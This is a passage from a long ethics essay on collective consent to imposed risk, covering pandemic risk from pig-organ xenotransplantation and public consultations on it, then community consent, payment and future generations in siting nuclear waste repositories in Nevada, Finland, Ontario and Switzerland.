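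The evidence on PERVs is mostly reassuring but limited. Mice with weakened immune systems have caught the virus from pig cells, but a 1999 study found no infections among 160 people treated with living animal tissue. A study of that size would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding no cases even if the true infection rate were nearly 2 per cent. Most of the patients had also only had their blood passed through pig tissue, rather than living with a pig's organ.

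Genetic engineering has since reduced this danger. In 2015 a team led by the Harvard geneticist George Church inactivated all 62 copies of PERV in a line of pig cells, and two years later researchers reported the birth of piglets with the viruses inactivated. Church co-founded eGenesis, the company that developed Falco's kidney.

Pigs also carry viruses other than PERVs. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a man the first genetically modified pig heart. *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation* (Merlocco and Hurst, 2024) reports that tests on the pig and the heart had shown no porcine cytomegalovirus, a common pig infection. The virus had been dormant in the heart, and doctors found it in the patient 20 days after the operation. Testing missed this virus even though researchers already knew about it, and they have no tests for viruses they don't know about.

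Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council argued in 2009 that pig tissue may be safer than human tissue, since hospitals can screen a herd of pigs for months but have little time to screen a dead donor. This may well be true for the patient, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because the infections human donors pass on are usually ones people already have, while the public worries about one that is new to humans.

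### Learning the size of the risk by taking it

Sparrow points out that nobody knows how large the risk is and that animal experiments can't settle the question. Probably the only way to find out is to transplant organs into people and wait, possibly for a long time, because retroviruses can stay hidden for years before they cause illness. A year without trouble is a good sign for a patient's kidney, but it is weak evidence about a virus that might take ten years to appear.

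The table uses three possible values for the chance that a single transplant starts a pandemic. Its figures assume that surgeons perform 30,000 pig organ transplants a year, that the risks are independent, and that a pandemic would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people.

| Chance that one transplant starts a pandemic | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
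| Expected deaths per transplant | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a pandemic within 30 years | 59% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| One outsider's risk of death per year | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 270 million |
| Uneventful transplants needed to rule out the risk with 95% confidence | 3 million | 300 million | 30 billion |

If the first column is right, each transplant kills ten people in expectation to extend one life, and no sensible person would allow it, but the operation is well worth doing if the last column is right. Surgeons would have to do 30,000 transplants a year for a century without causing a pandemic to rule out even the first column's risk of 1 in a million. If the risk were that high, those transplants would have a 95 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.

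Doctors can learn faster than this by looking for early warnings, such as pig viruses in a patient's blood. Years of negative tests would be evidence of a low pandemic risk, because a virus has to infect the patient before it can infect anyone else. But the tests only help if patients keep coming in for them.

### What the patient can and cannot sign away

Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, called xenotransplantation the inverse of immunisation, because a pig organ may save an individual but puts the population at some risk, whereas vaccination protects the population but occasionally causes a bad reaction in an individual. In the challenge trials, the main question about consent was how much danger people can accept for themselves. Here, even a perfectly informed patient who faced little danger herself could not waive the claims of the people she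 might infect. She is also an odd person to decide for them, since she has the most to gain from the operation.

At a 1998 conference on the subject, the ethicist Harold Vanderpool asked whether medical staff and the patient's close contacts should also have to give informed consent. But each person who consents can expose others who haven't. A patient's husband, for example, could agree to share her risk and then pass an infection to his colleagues at work.

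Doctors can instead try to catch an infection before it spreads, but doing so raises problems for the patient's own consent. According to Sparrow, the proposed safeguards would require her to provide blood and tissue samples, probably for the rest of her life. The authorities would keep track of where she lived and share her medical information with one another. She could not donate blood, might have to tell sexual partners about her transplant, and might not be free to travel to places without monitoring. If she refused to cooperate, she could face fines or detention, and if she caught a pig virus, the authorities could forcibly isolate her.

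Ordinary research participants may withdraw at any time without penalty. A transplant patient can stop helping the researchers, and could even have the kidney removed, but neither would undo an infection she had already caught. Agreeing to the safeguards is therefore more like making a promise than giving consent. People can usually withdraw their own consent, but only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. A promise to accept monitoring is for the public's benefit, so the patient can't release herself from it.

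It is unclear how binding a patient's promise to accept decades of surveillance can be. Someone with failing kidneys may agree without much idea of what the surveillance will be like, and she may feel that she has little choice. If she turned out to be infected, the state could quarantine her without her promise, as it already does with other people who have dangerous infections. The promise matters in the more likely case where she seems healthy and is tired of the tests. The problem is worse for children, who would have to keep a promise that a parent made. Merlocco and Hurst note that the small literature on children's xenotransplants has mainly been about the right to withdraw and whether legislation should guarantee follow-up.

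### The call to ask the public

Fritz Bach, a transplant immunologist at Harvard, was strongly committed to research on animal organs. Yet in February 1998 he and eight co-authors called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation until the public had decided whether the risk was worth taking. Seachrist, reporting on the 1998 conference for the trade press, quotes Bach's demand for a mechanism by which "the public can offer its consent to the risk". Bach and the neurologist Adrian Ivinson later asked why the principle of informed consent should not apply to a whole community when the whole community bears the risk.

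Most American transplant specialists disagreed. Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute told the conference that he agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion. He argued that public discussion could go on without a moratorium. David Sachs and colleagues thought that hospital review boards and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could judge the risks, and that new national bodies would cause delays and avoidable deaths. The FDA, which had already put pig transplants on hold in October 1997, rejected the moratorium and lifted its own hold trial by trial.

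Sachs's argument was weaker in 1998 than it would be now. No pig organ could keep anyone alive for long then, and the first pig kidney to last a year came 28 years later, so few patients would have died at the time because of a year or two of public debate. Some might have died later if the debate had delayed all the work that followed.

Canada took up Bach's proposal. In 2001 an advisory group working for the Canadian Public Health Association surveyed 1,519 people by telephone and held six citizens' forums around the country. At the forums, 107 people selected from random samples spent two and a half days questioning experts. At the end, 46 per cent voted a qualified yes to xenotransplantation and 19 per cent a qualified no, meaning not now but possibly in the future, which leaves about 35 per cent who rejected it outright. The group also found that people became more likely to oppose xenotransplantation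 when they learned more about it. It concluded that most informed Canadians did not support it "at this time" and recommended against clinical trials.

James Wright, a xenotransplantation researcher, instead added the qualified noes to the qualified yeses and concluded that about two-thirds of informed Canadians supported xenotransplantation as a possible future treatment. He may be right about what people thought of the technology. But if the forums were meant to give or withhold consent, the advisory group counted the votes correctly, because a patient who tells a surgeon "not yet" has refused the operation for now, even if she would like to have it next year.

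Wright had a better objection, which was that the organisers never told participants that an expert committee had already drafted regulations, even though the country's lack of suitable ones was among their main worries. This matters if consent must be informed, but it doesn't show that the participants would have voted yes, and refusing doesn't require the same information as consenting. The 107 participants could at most speak for themselves, unless somebody had given them authority to speak for the other 31 million Canadians. The government adopted no official policy and no trials took place, which some observers called a de facto moratorium.

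The Australian dispute began in 2000, when a hospital ethics committee in Sydney approved a small trial of insulin-producing pig cells to treat diabetes. A public row led to the trial's suspension, and the research council then set up a working party to consult the public. Its first chairperson, Kerry Breen, compared the process to the public "signing a communal consent form". But the working party asked only how xenotransplantation should proceed, whereas the Canadian organisers had asked whether it should proceed at all.

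Many respondents answered the first question anyway. In 2002 the working party received 97 written submissions, most of which opposed the procedure. A second round in 2004 drew 343 submissions and included public meetings in every capital city. The working party then recommended a five-year ban on animal organs but thought that strictly regulated trials of animal cells could cautiously go ahead, but the council banned both organs and cells.

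People who attend meetings and send in submissions aren't typical of the public, and surveys did not help much. In one commissioned by a drug company and a transplant charity, 70 per cent said they would accept an animal organ in a life-or-death situation. In another, for a group opposed to animal experiments, 31 per cent opposed clinical trials and only 5 per cent knew what xenotransplantation was. The 70 per cent were imagining themselves as the patient, so their answers don't show whether they would accept a risk from someone else's transplant, which is the only risk that needs the public's consent.

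In December 2009 the council lifted the ban after consulting experts, without asking the public again. If the earlier process had been like a consent form, this was like doctors becoming more confident about an operation and performing it on a patient who had refused it five years earlier. The council could reply that the risk Australians had objected to now looked smaller. That is a good reason to ask them again, and perhaps to go ahead, but it doesn't mean they agreed.

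### Back to the clinic

The moratoria ended long before pig organs worked well enough for patients to want them. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025) describe the later transplants in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper*. The Maryland hospital that had transplanted a pig heart in 2022 gave one to a second patient in September 2023, and he died 40 days later. In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a pig kidney into a 62-year-old man, who lived for 52 days. His doctors found no sign of infection with pig microbes.

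Results then improved quickly. *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026) reports that Tim Andrews spent 271 days off dialysis with a pig kidney before he received a human one, the first use of a pig kidney as a bridge to a human transplant. KSL's *'I was willing to try anything'* reports that Falco was the fourth person to receive a pig kidney at Massachusetts General and that no one has lived longer with an animal's organ. Larger trials begin in January 2027, according to *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (Vohnoutka, 2026).

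The International Xenotransplantation Association, the field's professional body, acknowledges in a position paper that pig organ transplants expose the world's population to new risks, including a remote risk of a pandemic. Surgeons had been putting pig organs into patients for three years when the paper was published, yet the association admits that public engagement over the trials "has not been systematically undertaken". It recommends an international consultation and says it is better to be proactive than to wait for a crisis.

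Even if the association carried out its plan in full, the public still would not have consented. The plan includes brochures, public forums, surveys, focus groups, a final report and a promise to adjust policy in response to people's concerns, but it never gives the public the power to refuse, which Bach wanted them to have. One motive stated in the paper is the fear that bad publicity on social media could hold back a life-saving treatment. The consultation might build the "societal acceptance" the paper refers to by making the public more willing to put up with the risk, and it might even improve the safeguards.

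### If the community is the whole world

Bach's critics thought he was asking for too much, but Sparrow thinks that Bach and most later writers were wrong to assume that only a nation's consent was needed. A new virus would spread to other countries, and patients could also bring the infection home after travelling abroad for a transplant that their own country forbids. So if everyone at risk must have a say, everyone in the world must have one. Sparrow doesn't think consulting everyone is enough either, because whoever makes the final decision is still deciding whether to risk other people's lives.

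He sees no way to get this consent. It would require a global forum representing every living person and an informed debate among all of them. No existing body has the democratic credentials to hold either.

Even if hypothetical consent would be enough, Sparrow thinks the world's people would refuse the risk if someone could inform them and ask. Most of them are poor and would take most of the risk for almost none of the benefit. They will never be able to afford a transplant, since even a cheap organ needs an expensive hospital to put it in. They would also suffer most from a new disease, as they have from HIV, because their countries have fewer doctors and clinics to contain it.

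The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt had proposed a solution to this in 2004. Alongside xenotransplantation, rich countries would pay for basic health centres for the billion people who lacked them, and would reserve some transplants for patients in poor countries. The health centres, funded by a $13,000 tax on each transplant, would also detect outbreaks early. Rothblatt argued that since the poor would gain from this arrangement, we can assume they would consent to it.

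Rothblatt's proposed tax would raise too little money. At 30,000 transplants a year, it would bring in $390 million, or 39 cents for each of the billion people. The plan would need either a much higher tax or far more transplants, which would mean far more risk.

Sparrow's objection is about fairness, and would apply even if the calculations supported the package. He agrees that poor people might well accept it, but he thinks rich countries already owe them basic health care, partly because those countries helped cause their poverty. In his view, offering that care only in return for accepting a pandemic risk exploits them, and agreement obtained this way carries little moral weight.

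Sparrow seems right about the consent. Suppose a man owes his neighbour a thousand dollars and will repay her only if she lets him store explosives in his shed. If she is desperate for the money, she may be wise to agree, but he can't cite her agreement as proof that the explosives are fair to her. The deal may still be better for her than no deal. If rich countries are never going to provide the health care they owe, refusing Rothblatt's package on behalf of the poor leaves them without clinics, and exposed to the virus anyway if the transplants go ahead. Sparrow answers that rich countries should provide the health care first and raise the question of transplants afterwards. That order is just, but it gives little guidance on what to do while rich countries fail to provide the care.

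Sparrow's starting point is also too strong. He says that the citizens of one nation have no right to risk the lives of people elsewhere without their consent, and that his worries apply as long as there is any risk at all. But he cites evidence that farming has helped viruses to jump between species by bringing different animals close together. On his principle, no country could even keep pigs without the consent of people elsewhere. Merlocco and Hurst suggest comparing the risk of xenotransplantation with the risk from animals that already live alongside people. If it is no greater, they see no need to restrict the transplants because of that risk. Sparrow's complaint about who bears the risk and who benefits would remain, but it concerns justice, and global consent would not be the only way to address it.

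### Does obeying the law count as asking?

A quite different view is that researchers already have the community's permission. It appears in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel 2026), which discusses bystanders in all kinds of medical research.

Steel begins with a puzzle from the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch. American research rules protect participants carefully, requiring a consent form and letting them leave when they like. But the rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent. If a volunteer in an infection trial might infect her flatmate, he has as much to lose as she does but less protection, even though he never volunteered. Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to justify, since participants and bystanders matter equally.

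One solution is to forbid nearly all risk to bystanders. In 2017 a panel considered trials that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that can spread through sex and cause birth defects. It concluded that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero", because third parties generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent.

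The other solution is to ask the bystanders. Steel argues that this can't mean requiring each person's consent, because almost every trial affects somebody, even if it only makes parking near the hospital harder. If each person could refuse, research would stop. He also thinks a universal right to refuse is incoherent. Suppose driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, but staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the downstairs neighbour. If both the pedestrian and the neighbour refuse, neither driving nor staying at home is permissible.

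It makes more sense for the community as a whole to decide how people may drive and how strong floors must be. Steel accepts this and thinks communities already make such decisions through democratic government. Citizens elect legislators, who make laws about research and appoint officials to enforce them. Researchers who obey the law of a legitimate state therefore act with the community's permission. A public meeting may improve the quality of that permission but isn't needed to create it.

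Real democracies represent some groups badly. Steel allows that a government can treat a group with such indifference or abuse that the government can't give permission on the group's behalf. But he wants to keep this exception narrow. If every failure of representation cancelled a government's authority over research, such failures would also cancel its authority over zoning, food safety and traffic, and no real government would have any authority.

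This is a powerful reply to Bach. In Steel's view, the FDA's decisions in 1998 were already a form of public permission, because the FDA answers to elected politicians. So was the Australian council's decision to lift its ban in 2009. On this view, the Canadian vote would count only as advice, whether 46 or 65 per cent were in favour. Governments regulate nuclear power and dangerous laboratories in much the same way. Someone might think a pandemic risk is too serious to leave to officials most voters have never heard of, but it's not obvious why pig organs need a special procedure.

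### A permission that stops at the border

Steel's argument is much less convincing as a reply to Sparrow. Americans have a say in making American law, so a permit issued under it can count as their permission. A farmer in Vietnam can't vote in American elections or lobby the FDA, so the permit can't count as hers, even if American democracy is working perfectly. Steel prefers democratic states to smaller groups because they take account of the broadest range of people through procedures we trust. That range is broad enough for most research, but it leaves out most of the people a pandemic would put at risk.

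The history of xenotransplantation suggests that a country could not protect its people by refusing consent on their behalf. Starting in 2001, the doctor Rafael Valdes used pig cells to treat at least 22 children and teenagers with diabetes in Mexico City, and two of these patients were Canadian. Hawthorne and colleagues report that researchers proposed or carried out xenotransplants in twelve countries between 1995 and 2010, and that nine of these countries had no specific national regulations in line with international guidelines. A virus from any of the nine could have spread to Canada regardless of what Canadians had decided.

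The World Health Assembly, which brings together the member states of the World Health Organization, has made the one decision at roughly the right level. In May 2004, after the controversy in Mexico, it passed a resolution with the support of 192 countries, urging governments to allow xenotransplantation only where national health authorities effectively control and monitor it. Someone sympathetic to Steel could call this the world's conditional permission, and it does weaken Sparrow's claim that no institution could speak on the matter.

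But many of the 192 governments are not democracies, so on Steel's own account they can't all pass on their people's consent. The resolution is better evidence of what governments were prepared to tolerate than of what their citizens had agreed to. It also covers how countries should regulate the procedure, and does not say that the benefits to patients in rich countries justify the risk to everyone else. And it only urges governments to act, so a country that ignores the conditions faces no penalty.

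Steel's suggestion for people whom no legitimate government represents might also help. He proposes reasoning as doctors do about an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors should sometimes wait until the patient can decide, but at other times they should do what is best for him, particularly if delay is dangerous and almost anyone would want the treatment. Steel's example is research on reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool in hot countries. Hardly anybody thinks people should suffer from the heat, so researchers may proceed even if nobody can give permission for the community.

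The world's population is rather like that patient, since nobody can speak for it, but pig transplants are not much like cool roofs. Steel says that researchers who are truly unsure whether a fair democratic process would approve their work have a strong reason not to go ahead. The only large attempt to put the question to informed citizens in Canada, in 2001, found a small majority against. The answer might be different now that scientists can inactivate PERVs and keep a patient alive for a year with a pig's kidney. It might also be different in countries with fewer hospitals than Canada. On Steel's test, there is a good case for asking again before the operation becomes routine.

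Steel could object that asking for permission takes time, and that patients die in the meantime. He argues elsewhere in the paper that respecting a community includes caring about its health, so engaging with it shouldn't slow useful research much. But in his examples, the community that has to wait is also the one that would benefit from the research. With xenotransplants, delay harms people with failing organs and may protect everybody else, so concern for health doesn't clearly favour speed.

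If nobody can obtain the world's consent, it may be more promising to protect bystanders directly, as the Zika panel proposed. A standard of near-zero risk to bystanders would give the Vietnamese farmer the same protection as an American, without requiring a world parliament. But it would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk to each person. If each transplant has a 1 in 100 million chance of starting a pandemic, each outsider's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 2.7 million, which most people would call near zero. Across the whole world, that is still 3,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 30,000 patients who receive kidneys. These deaths would almost certainly not occur in any given year, but a single pandemic could cause them all at once.

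A regulator could also limit the total risk, and pause the transplants if evidence from patients suggested that they were exceeding the limit. The World Health Assembly's conditions were meant to make something close to this possible. Surgeons would have to expand the programme slowly enough for slow-moving infections to show up, and keep following patients who feel well and would rather not come back.

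## Nuclear waste sites: a town's vote, payment and later generations

A government that wants to bury nuclear waste can ask the town where it would go, whereas nobody can ask everyone in the world about pig organ transplants. Some towns have agreed to take the waste. Under consent-based siting, the developer looks for a willing community, negotiates terms with it, and goes elsewhere if it refuses.

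Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and most countries with a plan for it intend to bury it in deep rock. Finland will put its fuel in iron-and-copper canisters in tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The main worry is that canisters will eventually fail and groundwater will carry radioactive material into wells and lakes.

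Even a bad leak would be far from a global catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people drank contaminated water and each received one millisievert of radiation a year, ten times the dose that Finnish rules allow, for seventy years. On the standard assumption that each sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, about 35 of them would die of it. If nobody noticed the leak for 10,000 years and the population stayed the same, it would kill about 5,000 people in all. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would cause two thousand times as many deaths within a few years.

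Nuclear waste repositories are a poor test of whether people can consent to an enormous harm, but a much better test of collective consent, because towns vote on whether to host them, developers pay the towns, and most of the people who will live above the waste have not been born.

### Nevada, Finland and Ontario

In 1987 the United States Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for a repository. The state could formally object, but Congress could overrule it by a majority in each chamber. Nevada's governor objected in 2002, and the House overruled him by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. The law also offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object, but Nevada never took the money.

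The repository still did not open. Nevada's politicians kept fighting it, and the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010. By then the government had spent most of the project's total cost, which News From The States reports as $15 billion or more. *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Congress has not funded the repository for over a decade, but that high-level waste cannot legally be stored permanently anywhere else. The White House now wants to rely on willing states. More than two dozen submitted proposals to the Department of Energy, which has picked five finalists. In August 2026 Nevada's senators reintroduced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, according to Senator Cortez Masto's office (*Cortez Masto, Rosen Introduce Bill to Overturn Law Establishing Yucca Mountain*, 2026). Although Nevada's legal right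 to object did little to stop the repository, the state's obstruction has worked as well as a veto.

Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto over a nuclear waste repository. The council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors on its island of Olkiluoto, approved the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, without a referendum. The municipality received no fee for hosting, but it collects property tax on nuclear buildings. The waste company Posiva also agreed to rent a manor that had served as an old people's home and to lend money for a new home. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the government granted an operating licence in October 2026, the first in the world for used fuel. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva cannot start until the regulator has made a final inspection,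 and it expects to bury waste until the 2120s.

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the country's nuclear power companies set up, invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste repository, and 22 came forward. It promised not to build without a willing host. In 2024 it chose the Revell site in north-western Ontario, after two communities had agreed to continue with the process. One was Ignace, a former mining and railway town of about 1,200 people, where roughly 77 per cent of poll participants were in favour. Its agreement with the NWMO is worth C$170 million over about eighty years. The other was the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community that lives closer to the site and has its own agreement with the NWMO. Its members voted to continue, but the Nation stated that they had agreed only to the next stage of assessment and had not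 approved the repository.

The Nation's agreement is like that of a patient who accepts more tests before deciding on surgery, and it holds only if the tests take place. Hutka (2026), in *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project*, reports that the federal government may designate the repository a project of national interest, which would let it speed up federal approvals. Public comment is open until 15 January, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026). If a designation cut the assessments short, the Nation could fairly say that it had agreed to something else.

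### Why an offer of money halved the yes vote

In 1993 the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested whether offering payment would make people more willing to have nuclear waste stored nearby. They surveyed Wolfenschiessen, a village near a proposed repository under a mountain called the Wellenberg. The repository was for low- and intermediate-level waste, which is less dangerous than used fuel. Interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository if experts and the national parliament had chosen their village. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident with a yearly payment.

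Solving for Pattern's blog post *Crowding-out* (2013) summarises the economists' 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*. Acceptance of the waste site fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent when payment was offered, so about 80 fewer people said yes. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

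Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is motivation crowding-out. People who would accept the waste as a civic duty stop thinking of it as a duty when someone offers to pay, and start asking whether the price is good enough. They may also have taken the payment as a sign of danger, reasoning that no one would offer them thousands of dollars a year if the site were safe. Or they may have felt insulted by what they saw as a bribe, or have been holding out for more money. Holding out seems unlikely, because when the researchers raised the offer for those who had refused it, only one person changed their answer. The danger explanation is harder to rule out, because a bigger payment is both more tempting and more alarming, and the two effects could cancel out.

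The interview format may also partly explain the result. People lose nothing by turning down money in a survey, and hearing the same question again with payment added encourages them to show that they cannot be bought. The events that followed support this suspicion.

| Who answered | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 305 residents, 1993 | Repository, no payment | 50.8% |
| The same residents | Repository, with payment | 24.6% |
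| Wolfenschiessen voters, 1994 | Hosting the repository company | 63% |
| Nidwalden canton voters, 1995 | Permission to mine | 47.5% |
| Nidwalden canton voters, 2002 | Permission for a test gallery | 42.5% |

In the real vote, a clear majority of the village said yes even though, as NEI Magazine notes of the later proposal, the village stood to gain financially. The comparison is imperfect because voters had had another year of debate and the benefits went to the community rather than directly to each resident. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that payment simply puts people off.

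In Nevada, money seems to have had little effect in either direction. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 people in the state and found that compensation did not significantly reduce opposition. Residents' willingness to accept the repository depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy. The Swiss team reported something similar in an earlier paper, *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues, 1995). People cared most about a fair procedure, and they disliked procedures with elements of an auction.

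The 80 or so residents who changed their minds are the most relevant to the theory of consent. They seem to have agreed to help their country with a problem, but they no longer agreed when the interviewer described the same repository as a paid service. A developer who wins a vote by appealing to duty and then treats the result as consent to a commercial deal has misunderstood what the town agreed to.

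### Neighbours who had no vote

The village's 63 per cent vote in favour was not enough, because only the canton of Nidwalden could grant the right to mine. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* records that 52.5 per cent of the canton's voters refused on 25 June 1995. It criticises this result for putting the federal government in a difficult position, since the government did not think politics should rule out a geologically suitable site. In 2002 the developers made a more modest proposal for a test gallery, which 57.5 per cent of voters refused. Switzerland has since removed the cantons' veto by law.

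The way people voted was also open to dispute. Nidwalden traditionally decided important matters by a show of hands at an open-air assembly. Eperon (1994) reports that in October 1994, with the repository vote in mind, its citizens moved such decisions to a secret ballot so that more people could take part. Secrecy must also have made it easier to vote against the wishes of one's employer or neighbours.

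The village accepted the waste site and the canton rejected it, so whether the people at risk consented depends on which group speaks for them. The idea of consent doesn't settle which group that should be. The village would live closest to the waste, but it would also receive most of the benefits, so its vote is a bit like a transplant patient's consent. A larger group includes more people who share the risk without sharing the money, but also many who are barely at risk.

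The same difficulty has come up in Ontario. Ignace is over forty kilometres from the Revell site. Two small settlements in Melgund, Dyment and Borups Corners, are nearer but had no vote on hosting. Melgund Recreation's *Local Voices, Big Questions* (2026) describes workshops in October 2026 where their residents could at least raise questions. The Eagle Lake First Nation, which regards the site as part of its territory, went to court over being left out. The fuel would have to travel more than a thousand kilometres from southern Ontario, past towns that get neither a vote nor a payment.

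Giving every town on the route a veto would be a mistake. A sealed container passing through creates a small and brief risk, and any one of dozens of towns could block a repository that the people beside it wanted. Towns on the route have a good claim to safe containers, trained firefighters and a hearing. Melgund's claim is much stronger, because its residents would live closer to the waste than the people of Ignace, and for just as long. It's hard to think of a moral reason why a municipal boundary should mean that Ignace can refuse the repository and Melgund can't.

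### Where the town gets its facts

Most of what a town knows about a repository comes from the organisation that wants to build it. In 2011 an environmental coalition called Northwatch toured Ontario towns that were considering volunteering to host one. *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (Algoma News, 2026) describes the stop in Wawa, where Northwatch argued that residents needed reliable information from more than one source. The NWMO had presented its case to the council nine days earlier. Northwatch was not neutral either, but residents who hear from both sides can at least find out where the two disagree.

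The NWMO has said that very old groundwater at the Revell site supports its safety case, presumably because water that has barely moved for so long is unlikely to carry waste to the surface. NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026) adds that the sampling was limited. Few people in Ignace could judge how much a few samples prove.

Taebi describes a worse case, which Wigley and Shrader-Frechette had studied. A company planning a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana invited communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". Enrichment plants are chemical plants, so this was true, but the company did not mention radiation or give a quantitative estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities farther away while ignoring those next to the proposed sites. Like the town with the falsified safety figures, the communities that volunteered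 had not consented to the plant the company meant to build.

An independent regulator can do much of the checking that residents can't. Finland's regulator and its outside experts have spent over 250 person-years on Posiva's project since 2000. But Eurajoki's council voted in January 2000, before nearly all of that work, and had no second chance to veto the project. Little is lost if a town refuses before any tunnels are dug, but a later vote lets residents consent with better information. Canada's staged process is meant to secure both advantages, and it would do so more reliably if the host communities could still refuse at the end.

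### Poor towns and paid consent

In *Consent and Nuclear Waste Disposal* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that repositories don't meet the usual conditions for informed consent. Scientists don't know enough about how a repository will behave over thousands of years to inform anyone, and the communities most likely to accept one are often too poor for their acceptance to be fully voluntary. A town whose mine has closed may find it harder to turn down millions of dollars than a prosperous suburb would, because it may see no other future.

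Paying such a town raises two worries. The first is undue inducement, where the offer is so attractive that people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. The second is exploitation, where people judge the risk correctly but accept unfair terms because their alternatives are bad. Better information helps with undue inducement but not with exploitation.

Undue inducement doesn't seem to be the main problem here. The Swiss residents became less willing to accept a site when they heard about the money, though they were well off and a poor town might react differently. In Ignace, C$170 million over eighty years comes to about C$1,800 per resident per year, which is welcome but unlikely to make residents ignore the risk of radiation. Jobs may be the larger temptation. The American offer to Nevada was much smaller per person but more objectionable, because the state could have the money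 only if it gave up its right to object before the site had been fully studied.

Exploitation is the more serious charge. Taebi accepts that compensation is fair when a town takes on a burden for everyone else's benefit, but warns, citing Hannis and Rawles, that it can become a bribe. He also worries that this could happen between countries. A multinational repository, which would take waste from several countries, has advantages for later generations, because there would be more kinds of rock to choose from and fewer sites for people in the distant future to dig into by accident. But poorer countries are more likely to be tempted by the money. If acceptance were the only test, waste could move regularly from rich countries to poor ones, with each host's agreement. Finland avoids this by banning imports of nuclear waste for disposal, but the ban also stops it from offering its good rock to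 a neighbour whose rock is less suitable.

Refusing to pay would not help poor towns, though. Ignace would still have a closed mine, and it would have one fewer option. The waste wouldn't go to a rich suburb instead, because a rich suburb would refuse it with or without payment. If the terms are unfair, the natural remedy is to improve them. The strongest case against payment is Sparrow's complaint about offering clinics to the world's poor. It would apply here if the developer paid for something the town was already owed, such as a clinic that the province had closed.

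Another reply is that the waste exists and has to go somewhere. PolicyRisk puts the American stock of used fuel at about 86,000 metric tons, spread over 35 states. The people living beside it mostly agreed, at most, to a power station and not to indefinite storage. When Nevada refuses a repository, they keep the risk. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving the waste where it is needs no consent. But it doesn't tell us which town should take the waste, and it doesn't justify producing more. A country that builds new reactors because a town has agreed to take the existing waste is using that town's help to create another waste problem.

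### Voting for people who are not born

If the waste is dangerous for 100,000 years, about 4,000 generations will live near it, but only one gets to vote. The others can't waive their claims, and they haven't authorized anyone alive to do it for them. Parents can consent to a child's treatment, but we expect them to decide for the child's benefit. Residents who vote on a repository have a conflict of interest that would disqualify a guardian, because they get the jobs and payments in their own lifetimes, while the danger from leaking canisters comes mostly later.

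Later generations will inherit the waste whatever happens, so they can't reasonably insist on a world without it. If they understood the choice, they would probably prefer deep burial to storage above ground, because surface storage is safe only while somebody guards and repairs it, and no government has lasted for even a tenth of the time required. Taebi quotes an international principle that waste must not "impose undue burdens on future generations", which also supports burial. This consent is only hypothetical, but it is a strong reason for burial.

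Shrader-Frechette drew nearly the opposite conclusion. She recommended keeping waste retrievable in monitored storage for at least a century, so that our descendants could use better science and make their own choice. This is attractive for a hundred years but less so with each extra century, since every generation that postpones the decision also passes on the cost and the danger. Finland in effect offers a compromise. Its repository will stay open for about a century, so people alive in 2100 will be able to stop the burial if they learn something alarming. After it closes in the 2120s, the state will take responsibility for the waste, and changing course will be much harder.

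Another argument is that later generations have no complaint at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a country that adopts a risky energy policy and buries its waste where an earthquake releases it centuries later, killing thousands. Under a different policy, different people would have met and had children, so those victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them. Parfit did not conclude that the policy was acceptable, and neither should we. Even if the victims are glad to have been born, they did not agree to be poisoned.

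### Wide reflective equilibrium at the Wellenberg

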